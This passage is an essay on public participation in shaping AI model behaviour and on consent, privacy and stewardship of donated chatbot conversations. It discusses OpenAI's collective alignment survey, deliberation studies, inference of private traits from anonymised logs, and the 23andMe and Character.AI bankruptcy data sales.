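OpenAI surveyed the public to find where people disagreed with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on the survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed five to 20 invented requests on which reasonable people might differ. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking and rated criteria for a good answer.

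OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the model on data about human preferences, so that training, rather than the Model Spec, may explain why the model ranked answers as people do. Without that training, the model's rankings might have matched the public's less often.

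OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But no researcher could read every response if the survey grew much larger.

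OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others to later work and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording where the Model Spec already agreed with participants, while others would have changed a principle. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and participants had less influence over higher-ranked rules because OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes to them.

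OpenAI had reasons for caution. Its reviewers considered whether more permissive rules could enable large-scale political manipulation, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. Participants had judged one example at a time, so someone could approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. These concerns are serious, but OpenAI could have asked participants whether the concerns changed their minds. It also did not check its final proposals with them.

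### Criteria written by participants

OpenAI later released more of what participants had written. The criteria are the main result of *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each request, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After removing unusable material, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

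Hitzig and colleagues published a full version and a short version of the criteria. The full version preserves disagreements. For example, when a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context, so no answer could satisfy both. The short version includes up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another, and in this case it left out both of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

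To score an answer with the full version, they add up the contributions of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. Each contribution depends on how many people rated the criterion:

Contribution = average rating × fourth root of the number of raters

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 12, which is 6 times the fourth root of 16. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10. One enthusiast can therefore have almost as much influence as 16 moderate supporters. Participants did not see the criteria that others added, so they could not rate them down.

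Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. These people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. In individual comparisons, people preferred the answer with the higher score slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the order of the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. Averages are easier to predict because some individual differences cancel out. The scores may therefore help a company choose a default for everyone, but they are a poor guide to what any one user wants.

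### Deliberation

A survey records the opinions people already hold. In deliberation, people hear one another's reasons and may change their minds. Citizens' juries and assemblies work this way, and their advocates think a considered judgment deserves more weight than a quick vote.

STELA, which Bergman, Marchal and colleagues published in 2024, uses deliberation to find norms for AI systems. According to Hamna and colleagues, it holds focus groups with under-represented communities in the United States. Members of these communities, which may be too small to affect a national vote, can explain in the discussions what they object to and why. But somebody still has to decide what to do when communities' norms conflict. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, cite STELA as an example of a method in which such conflicts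 remain a problem.

Deliberation can also start from particular failures. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, held four three-hour workshops with 12 people in total who used chatbots as research assistants. For two weeks beforehand, participants kept a diary of answers that didn't fit the situation. In the workshops, they discussed what had gone wrong, which of their values was at stake and what they would have liked to do about it. They then chose pictures as metaphors for working with a chatbot. One participant compared the work to herding goats, because a few always wander off. Participants also designed controls for the chatbot.

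Many of the failures were ordinary, such as invented sources. Others involved values that participants might not have mentioned in a survey. One participant asked for publications on antislavery movements and received mostly American material. The chatbot told another, who was planning mental health research, that the study would neglect lived experience unless it included people in crisis.

Participants imagined four roles for users: adjusting the model, examining its assumptions, deciding when not to use it, and developing shared norms with other users. Their designs included a map showing where an answer's evidence came from, sliders for trading one value against another, and a daily limit on use. Several groups treated refusing to use a chatbot as a reasonable response to a conflict of values, an option that none of the 80 projects in the 2023 review of participatory AI had given people.

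Nobody has built these controls. Participants, who all came from the researchers' academic networks, found it hard to translate values into buttons and sliders. Arzberger and colleagues admit that such features would be "performative" if they didn't steer the model. They also worry about making users responsible for repairing a product they did not build. One participant didn't know any tricks for writing better prompts and did not want to learn any.

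Letting users adjust a chatbot's behavior as they use it also suits some choices better than others. A historian can reasonably tell a chatbot to look beyond American sources. But a user experiencing a delusion could tell it to stop contradicting him, so some defaults have to hold even when the user objects.

### Standards for a particular institution

Enni and colleagues used deliberation among the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia to write rules for a narrower system, an AI interface for the encyclopedia. In the first of two workshops, the editors discussed how AI might change the way people get knowledge. Before the second, each editor worked through text that a language model had written, and they then discussed it together. The result was an "editorial standard", a document that sets out criteria for the system's answers and that the editors can revise.

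The researchers gave the editors real text because experts often recognise a bad answer but can't state the rule it breaks. The same is probably true of nurses, parents and many others whom a company might ask for abstract principles.

Enni and colleagues criticise attempts to democratise alignment that amount to "sourcing" values from part of the population and combining them mathematically. The criticism is fair when participants only supply ratings. It applies less to Collective Constitutional AI, where participants wrote most of the statements, although they didn't debate them. The task was also easier for the encyclopedia, because its editors share a purpose and are accountable for what it publishes, whereas the users of a general chatbot may share only their use of it.

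### Online communities as long-term partners

Zent and colleagues want researchers to work with groups that already make rules together. By an online community they mean people who gather around a shared identity and norms. Foldit's players qualify, but ChatGPT's users do not. Zent and colleagues think such communities could help with three weaknesses of surveys and ratings:

- People judge invented examples that have no consequences for them. Members of a community have to live with the result.
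- Researchers usually ask once, although people's standards change as they use a system. A community's rules and discussions record some of these changes.
- Averaging can produce a result that suits nobody. Members of a community can negotiate a compromise.

They illustrate the last point with a hypothetical forum for mental health support. Some members want to remove distressing posts, and others want to talk honestly about what they have been through. A moderation program that averages these preferences will remove either too much or too little. After a discussion, the members still disagree about which topics are harmful, but they agree to put a warning on posts about past struggles and to remove posts that encourage harm now. The researchers then add a model that distinguishes the past from the present. They could not have learned this rule from either side's ratings, because nobody had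 thought of it before the discussion.

Under one proposal, researchers would first read a community's existing rules and guides, so that members don't have to explain the basics. They would then join its discussions with the organisers' approval, and afterwards help members use the findings to improve those guides. The Reddit communities r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview have published guidelines for researchers, and Zent and colleagues consulted r/changemyview's moderators before writing about the forum.

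The paper argues for a position but doesn't test it, and its detailed examples are invented. It does cite some real collaborations, on systems that did specific jobs for people who understood the work. Wikipedia editors have helped build and audit models that assess the quality of edits, and people involved in a food donation service helped design a model that outperformed the service's earlier way of allocating food.

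Zent and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Active members may dominate discussions while people who only read are left out. An open process can attract people who want to sabotage the data. Some forums ban surveys because their members are tired of them, and a community that is a real partner must be free to refuse. It is also unclear how a company would combine the results. Communities may disagree about whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle, and some may express their wishes as written rules while others offer examples.

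### Who decides what happens to the answers?

General-purpose models may limit how much power any of these methods can give people. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), by Harini Suresh and colleagues, reviews proposals for public involvement in foundation models, the large general models on which developers build many products. It argues that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far direct intervention in such a model can shift decision-making power. A food bank's volunteers can picture what a bad allocation would do, but it is much harder for anyone to say what a model should do in thousands of uses that nobody has thought of yet. Zent and colleagues add that companies release new models so quickly that people's contributions may soon be obsolete.

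This limit applies to direct work on the general model. A school, a clinic or an encyclopedia that adapts the model for its own purpose can ask more specific questions of people who know the setting. But these organizations can't undo everything the developer built in, so the public would still have reason to want a say in the general model.

Companies' own practices limit participation as well. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at AI companies, between September 2022 and January 2023. Most thought public involvement was good, but few could describe much direct experience of it. The method they mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that such work gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect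 on the companies.

The interviewees gave practical reasons. Involving the public costs money before it produces anything, and many staff had no training in working with communities. Often no one was clearly responsible for this work, and those who did it got little recognition. Publishing the methods could give away commercial secrets. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Two brought up participation-washing themselves, so some people inside these companies shared the critics' concern.

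This was a small group, and Groves and colleagues recruited many of its members for their existing interest in participation, so typical employees probably knew even less about it. But some interviewees may not have mentioned confidential projects.

Researchers without commercial pressures have some of the same problems. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied how 37 participatory AI projects found participants and interviewed five researchers. Most projects recruited through organisations such as charities, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. This made it easier to earn trust but tended to bring in people who already thought the project was worthwhile, so one interviewee often approached strangers instead. Another described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without finding a partner.

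Even when a partner is willing, the results may not last. Three of the five interviewees said their partner organisations no longer used the tools they had built together. Some projects ended when researchers changed universities, and others when the organisation changed how it collected data. Partners sometimes gained in other ways, such as through funding or better records. Kim and colleagues did not interview the partners, who might have judged these benefits differently.

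### How developers explain the limits

Developers have three main reasons for keeping the final decision. The first is scale. OpenAI's staff know what they meant by the Model Spec, but they can't interpret hundreds of thousands of rankings themselves, so the company automated part of the work. It concedes that people may see the process as less legitimate because automated steps are harder to understand.

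The second is coherence. Some participants may want religious context in an answer and others may want it left out, but a model has to do one or the other. The third is feasibility. Some requests, such as the proposal that a chatbot should report crimes, need more than a change in training.

All three are good reasons for having specialists turn public input into workable rules, but not for telling participants nothing until the work is finished. A company could show them the draft, say which requests it had dropped and why, and ask whether the rules still reflect what they meant. It could ask only a random sample of participants, so the cost would not have to grow with the size of the survey.

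Public evidence of participation in AI companies has improved somewhat since Groves and colleagues found hardly any. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project released the anonymised votes and the code behind their constitution, and OpenAI released its participants' rankings and criteria. Outside researchers can now choose a different cut-off or give minority views more weight and see how the result changes. But the organisers of both projects still chose the starting examples, the method of combining answers and the rules that went into the final document.

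## What can contributors consent to?

Someone who donates her conversations with a chatbot usually agrees to a purpose the researchers describe, such as a study of whether chatbots flatter people. The researchers may keep the conversations for decades, and by then other teams will have questions and tools that nobody could have described when she agreed. Scientists who store blood and tissue have faced this problem for much longer than AI researchers.

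### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

With specific consent, a person agrees to one study. If a second team wants to use her conversations two years later to study how people talk about religion, it has to find her and ask for her consent again. This gives her a say over each use, but she may have changed her email address by then, and a lot of useful data goes unused.

Contributors who give broad consent agree once to future research that nobody has specified yet. An ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people, usually has to approve each new study. Broad consent is cheaper than asking contributors again for each study, and it loses fewer of them, but they have to trust strangers to turn down uses they would have refused.

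Dynamic consent lets contributors choose which data to share and for what purposes, see how researchers use the data, and change their minds or withdraw at any point. Jane Kaye and colleagues developed it for biomedical research, as Wildemann and Ambach explain in *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026).

Asking contributors to approve each new use works well only if they reply. Suppose 1,000 people have donated their histories, 60% reply to a request for a new use, and 90% of those agree. If silence counts as refusal, the team can use 540 histories, all from people who answer such requests. If silence counts as consent, it can use 940, but 400 of those come from people who may never have seen the request. A reasonable compromise is to rely on broad consent for routine studies and ask again about sensitive ones, though somebody then has to decide which studies are sensitive.

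### The Havasupai samples

Outsiders can easily get that decision wrong. Between 1990 and 1994, about 100 of the 650 members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University. Diabetes was common in the tribe, and participants believed they "might get a cure", according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. In 2003 they learned that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes these topics as highly taboo in Havasupai culture.

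One student's thesis used the DNA to argue that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia. *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, in The Independent, explains that Havasupai tradition places the tribe's origin in the canyon, and that the tribe's claim to be the canyon's guardian rests on that account. To a geneticist, research on ancient migration probably seemed the least offensive of the three.

Couzin-Frankel (2010) reports in *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* that some Havasupai members had signed forms allowing broad use of their blood. The scientist who collected the samples denied any wrongdoing. In 2010 the university agreed to return the samples and pay $700,000 to 41 members. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the forms covered the later studies. Mello and Wolf (2010) wrote in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what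 counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for future, possibly unrelated work.

Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm, because a claim about inbreeding among the Havasupai affects all 650 members, including those who gave no blood. Similarly, people who believe a chatbot harmed them might donate their chat histories to make chatbots safer, and later read a paper that describes people like them as gullible. Researchers could lower this risk by asking donors at the start which research questions they would object to.

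### What a model can infer about a donor

Researchers who share conversations often promise to remove names and other identifying details first. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a language model could still work out from the remaining text. They analysed complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. The donors knew the research was about what AI systems can infer about them.

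Of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection, 34.5% contained personal information. Donors seldom stated their age or gender outright, and more often revealed something about their work, habits or state of mind while asking for help.

Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, remove the messages in which donors described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then read what was left and guessed each donor's country, gender and age bracket. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

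F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Of the people the model classified as women, 76% were women (a precision of 0.76). It correctly classified 50% of the women (a recall of 0.50). These give an F1 score of about 0.60. The overall scores below are averages across the groups that give larger groups more weight.

| | Llama 3.3 | Simpler statistical model | Always guessing the largest group |
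|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

When Llama correctly inferred a donor's country or gender, it usually needed only the first 5% of their messages. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to infer that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani donors, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Someone may therefore learn facts that a donor had kept private, or act on false inferences about them.

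The country score probably overstates how well someone's country could be guessed after careful anonymisation. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed the names of people and places, but their description of the method suggests that they used a name-detection program only to audit the raw messages. If so, a question about bus times in Lagos could have kept the city's name. Guessing that someone who writes in Portuguese is Brazilian also takes no subtle inference. And guessing someone's country and gender is far from identifying them.

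The same caution applies to religion, which the model predicted for 212 Indian donors with a score of 0.71. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the same share of the donors were Hindu, a program that always predicted "Hindu" would also score 0.71 overall, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for Hindus.

Still, the study is a good reason to rewrite consent forms. A donor who reads "we will remove your name" may think nobody can learn anything about her from the rest of her contribution. An accurate form would say that a reader with the right software could probably guess her country and gender, and may be able to guess more with future software.

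### People who never agreed

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may describe his drinking, salary and temper without his consent. About 17,000 messages in Zaman and Garimella's collection dealt mainly with family life and relationships. Donation tools for WhatsApp can discard messages from people who have not consented, but here the husband's details are in the donor's own messages. Deleting his name doesn't help much, because anyone who recognises her will know who he is.

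Medical researchers ran into this problem in the late 1990s, when a man in Virginia read a questionnaire that a university had sent to his adult daughter for a twin study and found that it asked about his medical history. He complained, and federal regulators criticised the university's ethics board for failing to consider whether he was a research subject too. American rules can treat a living person as a subject if researchers obtain identifiable private information about them, whoever supplied it. A board may waive consent if the risk is minimal and it is impracticable to ask everyone, which would be the case for a chat history that mentions hundreds of people.

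A rule that everyone must agree would also have perverse results. A woman whose partner abuses her would need his permission before she could show researchers what a chatbot had advised her to do. Her interest in telling her own story should usually prevail when only a small research team will read it. Publishing the conversation is much harder to justify, because her partner's colleagues and children could then read it.

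### When can a donor still withdraw?

Most consent forms promise that people can withdraw. How much this achieves depends on where the conversation has gone by then:

| Where the conversation is | What deletion can achieve |
|---|---|
| On the donor's device | The researchers never receive it |
| In the research archive | The team can delete it, if it can still tell whose it is |
| In a published dataset | The team can leave it out of new versions but cannot delete other people's copies |
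| In a trained model | The developer would have to train the model again without it |

The chatbot company also has a copy, which neither the donor nor the researchers control. OpenAI used to erase deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. A court order of 13 May 2025, in a lawsuit by the New York Times, overrode that policy, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI began keeping deleted chats in mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June. Its obligation under the order ended on 26 September. A month later, OpenAI said in an update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding some data from April to September.

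Protecting privacy in a research archive can make withdrawal impossible. If the team destroys the list that links donors to their conversations, a thief learns less from the files, but when a donor wants to withdraw, the team can no longer find that donor's conversations.

Curators can withdraw a public dataset, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues) reports that ShareGPT, an open collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details.

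Training spreads the influence of each conversation across a model's billions of parameters, so a developer can't simply find and erase one donor's contribution. Retraining a large model without that contribution could cost millions. Researchers are working on cheaper ways to remove particular data, but it is hard to verify that nothing remains.

Consent forms should give a deadline for withdrawal. The team can keep a promise like "You can withdraw until 1 March, when we publish the dataset", even though it offers less than "you can withdraw at any time".

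### Minors and people in crisis

In the United States, research on children normally requires a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. In research on chatbot conversations, this rule may exclude the teenagers whom researchers most need to hear from. A 15-year-old who has asked a chatbot about being gay, or about violence at home, may not want to explain to a parent why researchers are interested. Ethics boards can waive parental permission when it would not protect the child, for example in research on abuse. But a 15-year-old would find it hard to judge how she will feel at 30 about having shared the conversations. Researchers could ask her again when she turns 18 and delete the conversations if she doesn't reply.

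Crises raise a similar problem with timing. A man in the middle of a delusion may be delighted to donate because the chatbot has told him that his ideas will transform physics, then be mortified a few months later. Most people with a mental illness can give valid consent, and turning them all away would make work like the delusion studies impossible. A better safeguard is to wait some weeks after a person first agrees, ask again, and open the files only if they still agree.

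When the user has died, as in one case from those studies, somebody else has to decide whether the conversations can be studied. American research rules and the GDPR protect only the living, although individual EU countries can pass their own rules about the dead. Relatives often have strong reasons to want the research done, but the user may have told the chatbot things he had hidden from them, and nobody can ask him whether he would agree to it.

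### Does the design of a consent form matter?

Wildemann and Ambach tested two improvements to the usual consent request in an online experiment with 205 Swiss residents. Participants asked a chatbot at least two questions about upcoming popular votes. The researchers then invited them to donate the anonymised conversation to help train an open-source Swiss model.

Some participants saw a label, modelled on the nutrition labels on food, which used icons to show where the system's data came from and how the project protected privacy. Some got a dashboard on which they had to choose how much of the conversation to share, for what purposes, where to store it and for how long. The experiment randomly assigned people to the label, the dashboard, both or neither. The share who donated hardly varied:

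| | Yes-or-no choice | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Label | 90.6% | 93.0% |

Overall, 91.7% agreed. The dashboard made people feel more in control (4.84 on a six-point scale, versus 4.35 without it), but the label did not noticeably make them feel better informed.

Many of the people who saw the dashboard used it to set limits. Of these 102 participants, 68% allowed only academic research, 60% wanted the data deleted once the research had served its purpose, and 47% insisted on Swiss servers. About a quarter held back part of the conversation. People who had only a yes-or-no choice probably had similar wishes but couldn't express them. Some of these wishes would be hard to honour, because companies can generally use an open-source model too.

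Wildemann and Ambach conclude that the interface had no effect on whether people donated. The evidence for that is weaker than they suggest, because only 17 people refused. Their estimate for the dashboard is compatible with anything from roughly halving the odds of a donation to quadrupling them. They also rely on a Bayesian test that compares "no difference" with an alternative in which every pair of donation rates is equally likely, even 5% and 95%. In a sample this small, that test tends to favour "no difference" over a small real effect.

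They also suggest that who asks, and for what purpose, may matter more than the interface. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, because every participant got the request from the same project. Two American studies that varied the recipient don't support it. Tran and colleagues showed 300 ChatGPT users 30 invented scenarios each, in which someone shared their conversations. Asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing personal details made people rate the sharing as more appropriate. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

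Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026), in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, asked about willingness to take part. Their 157 participants each judged 12 descriptions of studies, drawn from 864 combinations of seven features:

| Feature of the study | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|
| Anonymised data | Higher |
| Explicit consent | Higher |
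| Use of the data to train or personalise a model | Higher |
| Longer storage | Lower |
| Access for more people | Lower |
| A company rather than the federal government runs the model | Not lower |

The result for training is surprising, because a trained model can leak what it has learned. Participants may have thought mainly about getting a better product. Their indifference to companies is also hard to reconcile with the choices of the Swiss participants, most of whom ruled out commercial use. The Swiss participants' dashboard listed academic and commercial purposes side by side, which may have made them notice a difference that people overlook when they judge one scenario at a time.

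### Why real donors may behave differently

None of these participants actually donated anything. The Swiss donation was simulated, although people learned this only afterwards, and the other two studies asked about hypothetical situations. Agreeing took no effort, whereas real donors have to request a file, wait for it and upload it. In the German Facebook study described earlier, fewer than half of the people who were willing to donate did so.

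The Swiss participants also had little to regret sharing. They had asked a couple of questions about public votes, and some commented that the conversation contained nothing personal. They might have answered differently if asked to donate two years of messages about their health and marriage. The project was also presented as academic research in support of democracy, which made refusing awkward. The analysis excludes 86 of the 291 people who started, because they left before the end or failed an attention check. If all 86 had refused, the donation rate would have been 65%.

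### Use by default

Chatbot companies don't have to persuade users to donate their conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media investigation (Cox, 2026), found that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what each user seems to want and rate several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. This is alignment work, and the users are research subjects as defined at the start, since most of them probably don't know that anyone is reading their conversations.

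The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which may include where in the world the user lives. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs the conversations through a program that removes personal information, but acknowledged that the program can miss sensitive details. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

When Cox asked where OpenAI had told users about this, the company did not answer. After publication it pointed to a page on its website saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance", according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that the notice is at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice to anyone who looked for it. The setting that permits this review is on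 by default for ordinary accounts, including paid ones, and off for business and educational customers. Users can switch it off, but according to Tom's Hardware, doing so does not cover earlier chats, and deleting a chat may not remove copies that OpenAI has already anonymised.

Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats, and Anthropic says that people review conversations only if the user has turned on a setting that allows it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

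Default collection includes people who would never volunteer, so it avoids much of the selection bias in donated data. It is also hard to make a chatbot less sycophantic without looking at how it responds to actual users. But these are arguments for telling people clearly about the collection and letting them refuse. If many users would leave once they understood the setting, that is a reason to doubt that they have agreed to it.

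### What ethics boards and the GDPR require

Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent to the processing of data about health, religion, politics or sex life must be given in an explicit statement. Companies and researchers can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, such as the public interest, but they still have to tell people what they are doing with their data. Constantin cites a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies when an organisation collects data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify anyone. On her reading, hiding usernames from contractors doesn't exempt OpenAI from the duty. But the case did not involve OpenAI, and the court did not rule on whether a page on a help site is enough.

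The GDPR leaves other questions about donated conversations open:

- It accepts that researchers can't always specify every purpose in advance, and lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research". It does not say whether AI safety is one area or several.
- People who appear in someone else's chat normally have a right to know that researchers hold data about them. The researchers need not contact them if this would take disproportionate effort, but nobody has settled how hard they must try.
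- Researchers can refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research, which conflicts with the usual promise that donors can withdraw at any time.
- A trained model may or may not contain personal data. European regulators advised in 2024 that this has to be decided case by case.

American ethics boards review a study's purpose, its risks and the wording of its consent form, but much research falls outside their authority. A company that studies its own users with its own money usually needs no board, so OpenAI's contractors can read conversations that a university team would need approval to collect. The rules also generally stop applying once researchers can't readily identify the people in a dataset. A team could therefore remove the names from donated conversations and give the conversations to a second team, which could try to infer the donors' religion without review.

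Boards also differ in power. The committee in Zurich could only advise the team behind the Reddit experiment. Even a board with a veto may be tempted to approve whatever participants would accept, because willingness looks like consent. Alzughbi and colleagues argue that boards should insist on safeguards regardless of what participants would accept. Their results support this, since people were more willing to take part when researchers would use their data to train a model, even though training makes the data harder to withdraw.

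## Who should control what the public contributes?

A consent form is an agreement with one organisation, which may later merge, close or go bankrupt. Two companies that held very personal records have filed for bankruptcy since 2025, and each tried to sell its business, including the records.

### 23andMe and Character.AI

23andMe sold DNA tests by post. About 80% of its more than 15 million customers had agreed to let researchers use their data, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). When the company went bankrupt in March 2025, the court appointed a privacy ombudsman, Neil Richards, to advise on the sale. He drew on messages from worried customers. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reports that he could not be certain that selling the data was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policy, and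 that he recommended getting "separate, affirmative consent" from customers first.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb disagreed with Richards in *23andMe bankruptcy the privacy ombudsman's report* (2025). It said he had no evidence that ordinary customers would distinguish between a transfer in a bankruptcy and one in a merger. It also thought he should have considered whether a buyer who kept all of 23andMe's promises would be complying with the policy. The firm is probably right that few customers care which legal procedure moves their DNA records. But many would care who gets them, and a promise to keep the old rules doesn't give customers a say in that.

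The judge approved the sale on 27 June 2025 without requiring new consent. The buyer, a nonprofit called TTAM Research Institute led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, paid $305 million. The judge wrote that the deal involved a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense". Five states had argued that the sale would break their genetic privacy laws, according to MedTech Dive. Under the conditions listed in the Utah Attorney General's *23andMe consumer advisory*, the data stay under the same privacy policies, customers can delete their data at any time, and state regulators can verify the deletions.

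These are good terms, but customers were lucky that the winning bidder accepted them. *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies will sell genetic data again and that existing laws do not fully protect it.

Character.AI, the companion service in the Stanford study of well-being, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder was incorporated one day before Character.AI selected it. The proposed agreement did not require the company to keep the existing privacy protections.

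The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. They said the buyer could resell the chats and would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). They also quoted Character.AI's privacy policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the same policy allowed the company to disclose chat transcripts when selling itself or its assets, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A user who read only the first statement could reasonably have believed that her chats would never be sold.

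Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so people could keep using their accounts, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18. The announcement does not mention chats that adult users wrote when they were minors, which the states also wanted to protect. As of 4 December 2026, the sale still needed a judge's approval.

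Advance notice of a data transfer would give users some protection. Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change wants Indian law to require it so that people can delete their data first, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). But deleting chats does not remove their influence from a trained model, and Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes its models too. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had the right to use the data.

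A university team that collects donated conversations can also run out of money or lose the person who made the promises. Data stewardship means the rules and bodies that decide who may use contributed data and for what. There are five main forms:

| Form | Who decides? | On what rule? | How can a contributor object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access committee (UK Biobank) | The charity's staff and a committee it appoints | Health research in the public interest | Complain or withdraw |
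| Queries to data that stay in place (Sentinel) | A government agency, with the organisations that hold the data | Questions about the safety of medical products | No say in individual studies |
| Members' cooperative (MIDATA) | Each person for her own data, and members for the organisation | Consent to each project, after ethical review | Refuse a project, or vote if she is a member |
| Data trust | Trustees | A legal duty to serve the beneficiaries | Complain to the trustees or take them to court |
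| Community authority (Te Hiku Media) | A body that answers to the community | The community's customs and benefit | Through the community's own institutions |

### UK Biobank's access committee

UK Biobank is a charity that holds samples, genetic data and health records from half a million volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010. They gave broad consent to health research and gave up their rights to the samples. Researchers from universities and companies anywhere in the world can apply for access by describing their project. Staff check the applications and refer difficult ones to an access committee. Successful applicants pay a fee and must return their results for others to use. Participants can withdraw, but they don't vote on applications.

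This arrangement has produced many thousands of papers and attracted private money. A group of drug companies paid to sequence part of the participants' DNA in exchange for access to the results some months before other researchers.

In the best-known dispute over access, the Observer newspaper reported in 2023 that UK Biobank had shared data with companies in the insurance sector, although it had publicly assured people during recruitment that insurers would not get access. UK Biobank replied that it had not given out identifying information and that the projects were legitimate health research. Both statements may be true, but they would hardly satisfy a participant who had relied on the assurance. "The public interest" is a flexible rule, so if donors care about a particular exclusion, the steward should write it into the rules and let nobody waive it.

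Another dispute was about too little access. Participants had agreed to let UK Biobank obtain their medical records, but family doctors are legally responsible for their patients' records, and many did not release them. For years, the records available for general research covered fewer than half of the participants. An intermediary who can refuse on people's behalf may therefore also block something they wanted.

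### Sending questions to the data

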